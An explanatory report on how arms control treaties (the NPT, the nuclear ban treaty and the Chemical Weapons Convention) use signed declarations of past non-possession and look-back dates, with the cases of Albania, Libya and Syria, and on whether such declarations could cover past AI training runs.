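# Signed declarations of past non-possession: how treaties use them, and whether they could cover AI training

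## What a declaration about the past is, and why treaties set a date for it

Arms control treaties limit or forbid particular weapons, and many require each member state to make a declaration, which is a formal statement of what it holds, held or did. Most declarations describe the present. A government lists its missiles, chemical plants or plutonium, and inspectors can go and check. Some treaties also require a state to declare whether it ever made a banned weapon, or had one after a certain date. A government's claim that it never had the weapon is hard to check by inspection, because a warehouse that never held the weapon would look much the same as one that held it before the government destroyed or moved it.

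The same difficulty now arises for artificial intelligence, because any international limit on training AI models would begin after years in which no international body monitored training. A party could obey the limit from its first day and still hold a model from an earlier run that exceeded it, and the other parties might have little beyond its word about what it had trained before. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. Its size is the total number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The resulting model is a file of numbers called the model weights. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through one hypothetical limit, an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance, and open to monitoring, every run above a set number of FLOP.

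### Correct and complete

A signed attestation is a declaration for which a named state, company or officer takes legal responsibility. The signature gives the other parties someone to hold to account if the statement turns out to be false, but it is not evidence that the statement is true. For that they need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence, independent of the declaring party's word, on whether that party complies. Caughley, in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, splits verification into three steps: monitoring what a party does, analysing any evidence of a breach, and deciding whether a breach occurred. The hard part is establishing that something is absent, which Caughley notes is something "verify" can mean in plain English.

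A tax return shows why. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, mentions tax declarations among the everyday cases in which people trust one another and check anyway. Suppose a plumber reports three jobs. The tax office can ask for the invoice and bank record for each job and see whether the amounts agree. This tests correctness, meaning whether what the plumber declared is true, and it ends once the three jobs are checked.

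Now suppose the office wonders whether the plumber did a fourth job for cash. The return has no entry for it to check, so it has to look at other evidence, such as how much pipe he bought, what his customers remember, and whether he spends more than he reports. This tests completeness, meaning whether he declared everything he should have. Finding the fourth customer would prove an omission, but finding nobody would show only that the places searched held nothing, a result that either an honest plumber or a careful cheat could produce.

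Nuclear inspectors adopted this distinction rather late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the accounting and inspection system that checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's programme to strengthen that system in the 1990s, describes in an IAEA article (2003) how inspectors used to work. They checked that a state's first report was correct, then set up accounts for each location, tacitly assuming that the report was also complete. The discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991 made that assumption hard to keep. The same year, the agency's governing board told inspectors to test whether South Africa's first report was complete, and such tests have since become routine.

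The two tests call for different work. To check correctness, inspectors measure material at the declared places and close the books once a year. To check completeness they have to consider the state as a whole. Hooper lists the kind of question involved:

- Do the operating histories of the reactors fit the amounts of material in the report?
- Do imports of uranium and equipment fit the declared programme?
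- Do environmental samples contain traces of anything that the state did not mention?
- Have inspectors examined every plausible route by which the state could get material for a weapon?

Each question checks the declaration against another record, and inspectors can investigate any inconsistency. Much of this depends on the state's goodwill because, as Hooper points out, the work may require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from South Africa, where inspectors could go anywhere at any time. They found that establishing that a declaration is complete can require different methods and a different degree of intrusion from establishing that it is correct.

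Even then, some doubt remains. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) states that absolute assurance is not possible and uses the term "credible assurances" instead. The agency's strongest finding about a state, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. The agency draws it after evaluating all the relevant information it has and finding no indication of diverted material or of undeclared material or activities. Because the finding rests on a search that turned up nothing, it is strong evidence if the search was wide and the state gave inspectors access, and weak evidence otherwise.

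Caughley reports two positions on how much doubt about compliance is acceptable, both identified by the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat. Goldblat says most people accept that some violations will go undetected, as long as these are too small to matter, while others consider any violation intolerable and insist on total verifiability. Caughley expects the stricter standard to prevail if governments ever abolish nuclear weapons, because one hidden bomb matters far more when nobody else has any. For AI, Daley takes the more permissive position. He writes that "we will not prove the negative" and asks instead for monitoring that catches consequential cheating early enough for the other side to respond. This is a sensible aim for future training runs, but it does not help much with a run that finished before the monitoring began.

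### What governments use declarations for

The most familiar kind of declaration is a list for inspectors to check, which arms control specialists call a baseline declaration. Caughley defines one as giving the current numbers, locations and technical details of whatever the treaty covers, usually as of signature or of entry into force, the day the treaty begins to bind a given state. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on such lists. As Mayhew and colleagues describe it, the two sides regularly exchanged data on every missile, submarine and bomber that counted under the treaty, tracked each from the day it entered the accounts to the day it left them, and inspected a selection. Inspectors used the list to decide where to go, and the chance of a visit gave each side a reason to keep its list accurate. Inspectors could not learn from the list about a missile that was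 missing from it, which is why some treaties add inspections at places where no missile should be.

A declaration can also trigger further duties. *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Caughley and Mukhatzhanova, 2017) analyses a May 2017 draft of the treaty to ban nuclear weapons. Under the draft, each joining state would declare whether it had made, possessed or otherwise acquired nuclear weapons after a given date. A state that declared it had would have to eliminate its weapons or let inspectors confirm that it had already done so. Other states would be subject only to the ordinary safeguards.

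This trigger is weak because it depends on a truthful answer. A state that falsely answered no would have escaped the special inspection, at least until someone exposed the false answer, and the ordinary safeguards might not have exposed it. Caughley and Mukhatzhanova note that where a state has accepted only the basic safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes that declared material remains in peaceful use. It draws no conclusion about whether undeclared material exists.

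Finally, a declaration can replace inspection. Many states have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material, and sending inspectors to all of them would waste a small budget. Since the 1970s the IAEA has offered such states a small quantities protocol, an annex to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of its procedures as long as the state keeps its nuclear material below set amounts and has none in a facility. According to Hooper's article, about 120 states had or expected a protocol in March 2003. The IAEA's glossary says that the original version exempted a state from submitting an initial report on its nuclear material and from admitting inspectors, so the IAEA largely relied on the state's own statement that it had next to nothing.

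In September 2005 the agency's board recognised this arrangement as a weakness in the system. It kept the protocol but revised the terms. A state with the new version must submit a first report and allow inspections, and a state that has decided to build a nuclear facility cannot have the protocol. The board evidently accepted a state's declaration that it had almost no nuclear material as a reason for fewer inspections, but not as a reason to give up the right to inspect.

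Hooper writes that for these states, correctness and completeness are synonymous, a point that matters for every declaration of non-possession. In an ordinary declaration, the listed items are the easiest part for inspectors to check. If a state declares ten tonnes of uranium, they can weigh it, whatever else the state may be hiding. A declaration of "none" lists nothing for them to confirm, so it can be wrong only by omission.

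### What the date does

A treaty that requires a declaration about the past has to specify the period the declaration covers. The date it sets can serve four purposes, and a single date may serve more than one.

The date in a treaty can sort the parties into classes. The best-known case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). China, France, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

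A state's duties under the NPT depend on its class. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, although each has volunteered some civil material or facilities for safeguarding.

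The line was already eighteen months in the past when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. A state that first exploded a bomb in 1974 or 1998 would join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up any nuclear weapons it had. The line also depends on an explosion, which other governments have some chance of detecting for themselves; Mayhew and colleagues refer to the "inherent detectability" of tests in the atmosphere. The NPT could therefore classify its parties without requiring any of them to sign a statement about its past. If the line had depended on manufacture alone, a state with a few untested bombs in a vault could have been on either side of it, and outsiders might not have known which.

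The other three functions belong to what may be called a look-back date. This is the fixed date from which a party must account for its past, or after which past possession has legal consequences. It can limit how far back a party must report, as 1 January 1946 does in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without a limit, the word "ever" would require officials to search archives that may no longer exist and sign declarations about events that nobody alive can confirm.

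A treaty can set a date and require any state that had the weapon after it to submit to a verification inspection that other states avoid. The final text of the nuclear ban treaty sets that date at 7 July 2017.

The date can also exempt earlier possession. The May 2017 draft of the ban treaty set its date at 5 December 2001, and the president of the negotiations said she wanted to spare states a second verification of the same facts. Caughley and Mukhatzhanova identify these states as South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet weapons and given them up. They doubted that the exemption needed a date so far back, since the four could declare their past possession and the other parties could agree to accept the earlier assurances. They preferred a date tied to the negotiations.

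The argument for the exemption holds only because someone had already verified that the four states had given up their weapons. Setting a date to avoid checking the same thing twice is reasonable. But if nobody ever checked the exempted period, the parties would be agreeing to leave open what happened in it, perhaps because they see no way to find out. A limit on AI training that counted only runs after it took effect would leave earlier runs unchecked in this way.

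### Made, acquired, held

The verbs in a declaration matter as much as the date. "We did not make it", "we did not acquire it" and "we do not hold it" are separate claims, and a state may be able to truthfully make one but not another. In 1993 South Africa could truthfully say that it held no nuclear weapons, but not that it had never made any. In the first years after the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its soil that it had not built as an independent state.

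Article II of the NPT, in the UNODA text, forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, and also to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, so it bans buying a bomb, accepting one as a gift and building one. The article applies only to what a state does after it joins. A state that had built bombs and scrapped them before joining would not violate it, and the article does not require the state to disclose that it once had them.

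Each claim also calls for different evidence. "We do not hold it" is about the present, and inspectors can at least search for the item itself. "We did not make it" is about a process that may have left waste, worn equipment, purchase records and people who remember it. "We did not acquire it" can be the hardest to test, because a state that took delivery of a finished weapon may never have had a factory to leave such traces.

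A state that declares only that it has made no nuclear weapons since a certain date may still own weapons it made earlier. Caughley and Mukhatzhanova suggest wording for the ban treaty that would close this gap, under which each party would declare whether it possessed any nuclear weapons on 27 March 2017, the day the negotiations opened, and whether it had manufactured or otherwise acquired any after that. An AI declaration would also need to cover both possession on the date and later acquisition. A company that has trained nothing since the date may still have a large model it trained earlier, and one that has never trained a large model may hold a copy of somebody else's weights.

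## The nuclear ban treaty: declaring past possession, with 7 July 2017 as the date

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, forbids its parties to develop, make, possess, use or host nuclear weapons. UNODA's *Treaty overview* records that a UN conference adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, and that it entered into force on 22 January 2021. The nuclear-armed states did not take part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty.

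The negotiators still wanted a text that a nuclear-armed state could join one day, which made the NPT's categories awkward to reuse. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but do not count as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Mukhatzhanova explains, in her half of a study with Caughley, that a ban treaty built on the NPT's definition would have needed a special reference to the possessors outside the NPT, which might have made it harder for them to join. The ban treaty instead has every state classify itself in a declaration.

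### Three questions and a signature

The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Under Article 2, a party must send a declaration to the UN Secretary-General within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that party. The declaration must state:

- whether the party owned, possessed or controlled nuclear weapons before joining, and eliminated its weapons programme;
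- whether it owns, possesses or controls any now;
- whether another state has any on the party's territory, or in any other place under the party's control.

The Secretary-General sends the declarations to the other parties. Article 2 does not require documents, an inventory or an account of how a state destroyed a former arsenal, and it assigns nobody to check the declarations.

Mukhatzhanova had considered a fuller declaration, with past and present figures for warheads and for the plutonium and enriched uranium made for them. She expected disagreement over whether a "stockpile" includes the missiles, and she noted that some armed states may not know exactly how much military material they have. Because the conference was due to finish on 7 July, she suggested letting a later meeting of the parties decide what the declarations should contain. The final text does not specify these figures,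 and UNODA says the treaty prescribes no standard form for declarations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) provides four forms in its *Model declarations under article 2 of the Treaty*, one each for states that never had nuclear weapons, states that had them in the past, states that host another country's weapons, and states that still have their own. In the last, the one-page *Model Article 2 declaration for States retaining nuclear weapons*, the state declares that it "owns, possesses or controls" nuclear weapons, that it ran a programme to build them, and that it hosts no foreign ones, then signs. A state could complete this form without giving the number or location of its weapons.

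The declaration covers whether a state owned, possessed or controlled a nuclear weapon, but not whether it tried to build one. A state that worked on a bomb for years and stopped before finishing one can truthfully answer no, even if it still has the designs and the people who drew them.

Article 2 requires a state to declare whether foreign nuclear weapons are on its territory now, but not whether they were there in the past. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a yearly review by Norwegian People's Aid, reports in its 2026 edition that at least 19 states probably once hosted, in some cases unknowingly, American, Soviet or British nuclear weapons that have since been removed. A government could therefore, in principle, sign a false statement about its own territory in good faith.

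### How 2001 became 2017

The draft that the conference president circulated on 22 May 2017 put a cutoff date, 5 December 2001, in the declaration itself, to spare South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine a second verification. That day was reportedly chosen because of the Lisbon Protocol, under which the three former Soviet republics joined the START I arms reduction treaty and undertook to return the warheads on their soil to Russia.

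Mukhatzhanova pointed out that the December 2001 date did not fit the reason given for it. That was the deadline for the START I limits as a whole, and the three republics had already carried out the protocol by the end of 1996. The draft would also have exempted more states than the four it was meant for, because any government that had scrapped a secret arsenal before then could have kept silent about it.

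She mentioned 1 January 2017 and the closing day of the conference as possible dates, besides 27 March 2017, the opening day of the negotiations. She also considered setting no date, which would have required the four states to declare their past possession.

The final treaty combines two of these options. Article 2 sets no look-back date, so a party must declare past possession however long ago it ended. Article 4(1) applies to a state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty, and eliminated its programme before joining. Only such a state must let an international authority verify the elimination. South Africa therefore has to disclose that it once had bombs but does not have to prove again that it got rid of them. This seems better than the draft, which would have exempted South Africa from disclosure too.

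The later date also has a drawback. Suppose a government secretly built a few weapons and scrapped them in 2010. Under the draft, an honest declaration would have led to verification. Under the final text, the government must still disclose the weapons, but it does not have to accept verification under Article 4(1) because they were gone before 7 July 2017. No such case is known, and none of today's nine nuclear-armed states can avoid Article 4 by disarming before joining, because all of them had weapons after that date. But if a state had a secret arsenal, the other parties would have to rely on its word about when it got rid of the weapons. Article 2 does not require the state to say when it did so, although its duty to accept verification depends on the answer.

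John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, objected to a different part of the May draft. It would have given IAEA inspectors full access to places "associated with a nuclear weapon programme" but required them to request access to other places case by case. According to Mukhatzhanova, Carlson argued that the agency could not reach the required conclusions without also inspecting places that the state had not linked to the programme.

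Mukhatzhanova traced the wording to the IAEA's 1993 report on South Africa, which used it to describe the access inspectors would have after they finished checking the country's inventory. The drafters had turned a rule for follow-up visits into the rule for the main inspection. She recommended simply requiring a former possessor to provide all the information and access inspectors need.

The negotiators dropped the restrictive sentence but did not adopt her proposed replacement. Under Article 4(1), the state must "cooperate" with the authority and accept IAEA safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere. This resolves the safeguards part of Carlson's objection. It is still unclear what the duty to cooperate includes, and New Zealand has commissioned research on what "cooperate" means in international law.

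### Four states under the final text

A state that has never had a nuclear weapon and joins in 2027 would answer no to all three questions. Article 3 would require it to keep, at a minimum, the IAEA safeguards obligations it already has. If it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, it must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, it has no further reporting duties unless the parties agree on some in an action plan.

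Now suppose the state had built six bombs and dismantled them in 1990. It must disclose this within the same 30 days, but after that it has the same duties as the state that never had any. Article 4(1) does not apply because the bombs were gone before 7 July 2017, and Article 4(2) does not apply because the state owns none today.

A truthful declaration by South Africa has to acknowledge the weapons it dismantled before the IAEA examined its programme in 1993. Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on its soil when it became independent, but whether it "owned, possessed or controlled" them is open to argument. Mukhatzhanova assumed that a declaration without a date would require Kazakhstan to declare past possession too.

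If the state had dismantled its six bombs in 2020 instead, it would make the same declaration under Article 2, but Article 4(1) would apply. An international authority would verify that the programme had been irreversibly eliminated and report to the other parties. The state would have to accept the stronger safeguards described above within 18 months, and report on its progress at every meeting of the parties until it had met these obligations.

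A state that still has its weapons can also join. It declares them, takes them out of service immediately and, within 60 days, submits a plan for destroying them. The authority negotiates the plan with the state, and the parties then decide whether to approve it. In 2022 the first meeting of the parties set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons. When the weapons are gone and the new safeguards are in force, the state sends the Secretary-General a final declaration that it has met its obligations.

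None of these provisions fits well if a state destroyed its last bomb in 2020 but kept the factory that made it. Read literally, Article 4(1) covers only a state that has eliminated its whole programme, and Article 4(2) covers only a state that still has weapons, so this state would fall under the lighter rules of Article 3. The other parties could make a good argument against that reading, because the general law of treaties requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in the light of its purpose, as Caughley and Mukhatzhanova note in discussing another gap in the draft. But lawyers would have to settle the argument, and it would arise only if the state had admitted to having had the bomb.

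The trigger in the final text has the same weakness as the draft's, because a state that disarmed in 2020 can avoid Article 4(1) by falsely declaring that it never had a nuclear weapon. Evidence against the declaration would have to come from the ordinary safeguards, another government's intelligence or someone inside the programme.

### How much checking stands behind a "no"

The ban treaty combines the signed declaration in Article 2 with the IAEA's safeguards, which Article 3 keeps in place, so a signature does not entirely replace verification. Article 3 has also extended safeguards to more states. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that three parties without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, Guinea-Bissau, Palestine and Timor-Leste, came under the 18-month deadline, and all three brought an agreement into force. Benin, Cabo Verde, and Sao Tome and Principe did so between signing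 the treaty and ratifying it.

However, the safeguards vary a good deal in strength. The basic comprehensive agreement generally lets inspectors draw conclusions only about material the state has declared. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them more information and wider access so they can also look for undeclared material and activities. Article 3 does not require every party to have an Additional Protocol. On the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's reading, a party that had a protocol in force when the treaty took effect in January 2021 must keep it, but a party that had only the basic agreement does not have to add one. At the end of 2025, 53 of the 74 parties had both agreements in force and 21 had only the basic one.

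In January 2025, Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands each declared that they had never owned, possessed or controlled nuclear weapons and hosted none, but the three are subject to different levels of inspection. Indonesia has an Additional Protocol in force, so inspectors have the means to look for undeclared activities there. Sierra Leone has signed one but had not brought it into force by the end of 2025. Solomon Islands has only the basic agreement, and the original small quantities protocol suspends most of that. Its declaration to the Secretary-General therefore rests largely on another of its own statements, that it has almost no nuclear material.

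The arrangement works tolerably well, mainly because nobody seriously suspects states such as Solomon Islands of having built a bomb. The weakest safeguards mostly apply to states with nothing that could supply a weapons programme. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor identifies only two parties, Malaysia and Venezuela, that have nuclear facilities but no Additional Protocol in force. Inspectors there have more to watch than in states without facilities, and they have fewer powers to search for anything undeclared than an Additional Protocol would give them.

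Because the treaty exempts earlier possession, Belarus could join and keep only the basic safeguards. It gave up its Soviet weapons in the 1990s, so they would not bring it under Article 4(1), and it has signed an Additional Protocol but not brought it into force. It would have to declare any Russian warheads now on its territory and have them removed, but hosting another state's weapons does not trigger the stronger safeguards either.

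A "no" under Article 2 is thus credible mainly because of an inspection system decades older than the treaty and what outsiders already know about a country's reactors and laboratories. An agreement on AI training would start with no comparable inspectorate, and the parties that others most want to check would control many of the relevant data centres.

### A record without a hard case

Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to submit declarations* (2024) reports that by July 2024, 68 of the 69 states that were parties at the end of 2023 had submitted a declaration, including South Africa and Kazakhstan. The exception was Grenada, whose deadline had passed in October 2022. Three states that joined later submitted declarations in January 2025, bringing the total to at least 71.

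The Monitor's chapters on declarations record no dispute over any answer. This lack of disputes is weak evidence that the system can detect a false answer, because nearly all the parties are countries that nobody thought had nuclear weapons, and the histories of South Africa and Kazakhstan were public long before they filed. No party has yet made a declaration that triggered Article 4(1) or 4(2), so the date of 7 July 2017 has had no practical effect.

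The body that would act on such a declaration does not exist either. Article 4(6) requires the parties to designate a "competent international authority" to negotiate and verify the elimination of weapons programmes. The parties have given the preparatory work to an informal group, which is still considering what form the authority should take. Malaysia and New Zealand led the group until the parties met in March 2025, when the parties renewed its mandate and the Philippines replaced New Zealand.

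New Zealand's co-chair made the supporters' case at that meeting that verification under the ban treaty would be cooperative (United Nations 2025, automatic transcript). Cold War inspectors had to assume that the other side prized its weapons and might cheat. He said that a state joining the ban treaty has concluded that its weapons have zero or negative value, and will want to show everyone that they are gone. He still expected highly intrusive inspections, but he thought the parties could tailor them to each state and build them from existing tools.

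He also described a model from researchers at Princeton University and UNIDIR that avoids exposing weapon designs. The disarming state moves all its weapons-usable material into one secure area, which the IAEA monitors. It opens the rest of its nuclear complex, where inspectors confirm that no warheads or material remain. The state then dismantles its own weapons, while inspectors measure the material that comes out for dilution and disposal. At the end, they compare the total with the amount the state declared at the start.

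This could work well for a state that wants to be believed. But the final comparison tests the material against the state's own declaration, so it would miss any material the state left out and hid elsewhere. Only the search of the open part of the complex, or evidence from outside it, could reveal the omission. An honest state may also have trouble if it does not know exactly how much material its factories produced over several decades. The co-chair's argument about motives is inconclusive, since a government might want the credit for disarming and still keep a few bombs in case its neighbours cheat.

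At the same meeting, Austria urged the parties to use the IAEA's experience in South Africa, which it saw as a close match for the case of a state that disarms before joining. It also proposed the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests as the authority for the treaty's own test ban, and hoped for a decision at the first Review Conference.

That conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, when the treaty had 75 parties. Its members stressed the need to advance a mechanism for verifying disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The Associated Press report, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, describes outcomes on other subjects. The parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, put off a trust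 fund for victims, and called on the nuclear-armed states, which all boycotted the conference, to keep their weapons under human control.

PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari*, a summary by an Italian campaign group, adds that delegations discussed the technical side of verification. None of these accounts reports a decision to designate the authority. The parties are due to meet next in November 2028, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. If a state that has, or recently had, nuclear weapons joins before the parties have designated an authority, Article 4(6) requires the Secretary-General to convene an extraordinary meeting to decide what to do.

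## The Chemical Weapons Convention: accounting for everything since 1946

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. It forbids its parties to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Its 193 parties include the countries that held the largest stockpiles, so its declarations have faced a much harder test than those under the nuclear ban treaty. It also has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

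### What a state must declare

A new party has 30 days to send in its declaration, the same deadline as under the ban treaty, but it has far more to report. According to the text in OPCW's *Article III*, it must declare:

- whether it has any chemical weapons, or whether there are any in places under its control, with their locations, quantities and a detailed inventory;
- whether it has transferred or received any chemical weapons since 1 January 1946;
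- whether it has had a plant for making chemical weapons at any time since that date, and whether it has transferred or received equipment for one;
- any laboratory, test site or other establishment whose main purpose at any time since that date was to develop chemical weapons.

It must also submit plans for destroying its weapons and plants, and name the chemicals it keeps for riot control.

Unlike the ban treaty, Article III does not require a state to declare whether it ever had the weapon. A government that made nerve gas in the 1950s and burned all of it in the 1970s has no weapons to declare, but it must still declare the factory. The annex on production plants, OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, requires the names of the companies that ran the plant, its location down to the building, the tonnage of each chemical it made, and the dates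 when production began and ended. If the plant no longer exists, the state must report when and how it was destroyed.

This is easier to check than a bare statement about past possession. Inspectors can locate a factory and compare its declared output with the declared stockpile and any records of destruction. The question about transfers covers weapons that a state got from abroad. Both the sender and the receiver must answer it, so inspectors can compare their answers. The comparison will not help if both governments lie or neither kept records.

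Article III requires states to declare laboratories used "primarily" to develop chemical weapons, even if they never produced a usable one. This narrows the gap that the ban treaty leaves for unfinished weapons, but a site that developed weapons alongside a larger civilian or defensive programme may not meet the "primarily" test.

The drafters expected some old records to be missing. A state that lacks full details of equipment transfers between 1946 and 1970 must declare whatever information it still has and explain why it cannot provide the rest. Without this allowance, honest governments would have to guess or break the rules, but officials who want to hide a sale from 1965 can also use it by saying that the file is lost.

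### The other dates

The Convention sets several other dates, which mostly deal with weapons left over from the two world wars.

| Date | Weapons concerned | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1925 | Any made in this period | The state declares them as "old" and, once the OPCW confirms their age, disposes of them as toxic waste |
| 1925 to 1946 | Those made in this period that have decayed too far to use | The state declares them as "old" and must destroy them, but the OPCW's Executive Council can relax the deadline and order of destruction |
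| 1 January 1977 | Those buried on the state's own territory before this date | The state may leave them out of its declaration while they stay buried |
| 1 January 1985 | Those dumped at sea before this date | The state may leave them out of its declaration |

The category of old weapons spares countries such as Belgium, where farmers still find gas shells from the First World War, from following rules written for modern arsenals. Weapons made between 1925 and 1946 qualify only if they no longer work, so a shell from 1940 that is still usable is an ordinary chemical weapon.

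A separate category covers weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the host state's consent. Both states must declare these. The main example is the large quantity of munitions that Japanese forces left in China.

The exemptions for burial and dumping are more generous. They have a practical purpose, since recovering corroded shells from the seabed can be more dangerous than leaving them there, but they leave a lot of material unaccounted for. After the Second World War the Allies dumped tens of thousands of tonnes of German chemical munitions in the Baltic alone. If a state's production records show more gas than it has in store, its officials can say that the navy dumped the rest at sea in the 1960s, and inspectors may have no way to check.

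### How inspection follows from the declaration

A state that declares weapons must give inspectors access to them straight away. Inspectors also visit each declared production plant between 90 and 120 days after the Convention takes effect for the state, to confirm that production has stopped. The state has to disconnect the equipment, seal the pipes with metal plates and cut the road and rail links for heavy transport. At least 180 days before it starts to demolish the plant, it submits a detailed plan with an inventory of everything it will destroy. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, must approve the plan, and inspectors then watch the work on site.

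The procedure is thorough, but these inspectors have nothing to visit in a state that declares no weapons and no weapons plants. The OPCW also inspects civilian factories that handle certain dangerous chemicals, which makes misuse harder, but those inspections would not cover a hidden weapons store.

A government with doubts about another state can ask it for clarification, either directly or through the Executive Council, and the state must answer within ten days. The government can also request a challenge inspection, which allows an OPCW team to go to any place in the suspected state, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

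No government is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection, though it looks like the ideal tool for testing a declaration of "none". A government that requests one must name a place, which may reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The suspected state may also retaliate with a request of its own.

The procedure also gives a cheating state time to hide evidence. The OPCW warns the state at least 12 hours before the team lands, and the state can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter. The state must record the vehicles that leave in the meantime, but five days might be enough to clean up a small laboratory, so a search that found nothing would be weak evidence of innocence. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure that its rivals will never use it,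 but none of the three false declarations described below was discovered through such an inspection.

### Albania's forgotten stockpile

Albania was a party to the Convention from the day it took effect, but declared no chemical weapons for the first five years. In late 2002 Albanian officials came across several hundred containers in old army bunkers near Tirana, holding about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard gas. Some of the containers reportedly had Chinese markings, and Albania's former communist government had probably imported the chemicals in the 1970s.

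Albania told the OPCW about the stockpile in 2003 and finished destroying it in July 2007, the first declared possessor to do so. Its earlier failure to declare the weapons was almost certainly an honest error. The communist government had fallen more than a decade before, crowds had looted the army's depots in 1997, and the officials who found the containers reportedly had no paperwork for them. The government also reported the find itself, when it could easily have kept quiet.

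Albania's declaration was still false. Whoever signed it could report only what the state's records contained, and inspectors had no declared site where they could discover the mistake. A requirement to search old military depots before signing might have helped. A law that punished deliberate lies would not have, because there is no sign that anyone lied.

### Libya's undeclared shells

Libya joined the convention in early 2004, soon after its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals for making weapons, and over 3,500 empty bombs, which workers crushed within weeks while inspectors watched. Libya had destroyed roughly half of the mustard agent by February 2011, when the equipment broke down and then the uprising against Gaddafi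 began.

In November 2011, a month after rebels killed Gaddafi, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that the find included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. Together with a few aerial bombs and other containers, the shells held a little over a tonne of agent. Libya finished destroying its mustard, including the previously undeclared stock, in January 2014.

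Gaddafi's government had declared about 95% of its mustard agent by weight, but it had left out the agent that was already in shells and ready to fire. Inspectors had been visiting Libya for seven years by then without learning of the shells. Gaddafi's motive is unclear. Poor record-keeping could explain some of the omission, but it is harder to believe that an army forgot several hundred filled shells while its government was declaring empty ones.

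### Syria's declaration of 2013

Syria joined on 14 September 2013, less than a month after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but agreed to disarm under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and ships had carried them out of the country by mid-2014. The OPCW later verified that all of these chemicals and all 27 declared production plants were gone.

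The inspectors soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, a small group of specialists, to check whether the declaration was correct and complete. They met Syrian officials many times, interviewed people who had worked in the programme, asked for documents, visited sites and took samples. When the results did not match the declaration, they recorded an "outstanding issue" and asked Syria to explain it.

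In late 2020, for example, the team took samples from several large containers, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in them that Syria had never declared producing. The OPCW judged Syria's explanation insufficient. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in May 2021 that the agent might mean Syria had hidden some production (Global Issues, *Nearly 8 years on, 'gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies' remain*, 2021). The team opened a new issue on the finding.

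Syria often responded to such findings by amending its declaration, doing so 17 times by 2021. Each amendment added information but also confirmed that the previous version had been incomplete. Syria could admit whatever the inspectors had already found and wait to see what they found next. Syria also delayed the inspectors' work, for instance by refusing a visa to the team's lead technical expert.

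The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared, or whose fate nobody had verified.

Syria's use of chemical weapons was further evidence against the declaration. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah with sarin and chlorine in March 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals left the country. If they were right, Syria had either kept some sarin or made more.

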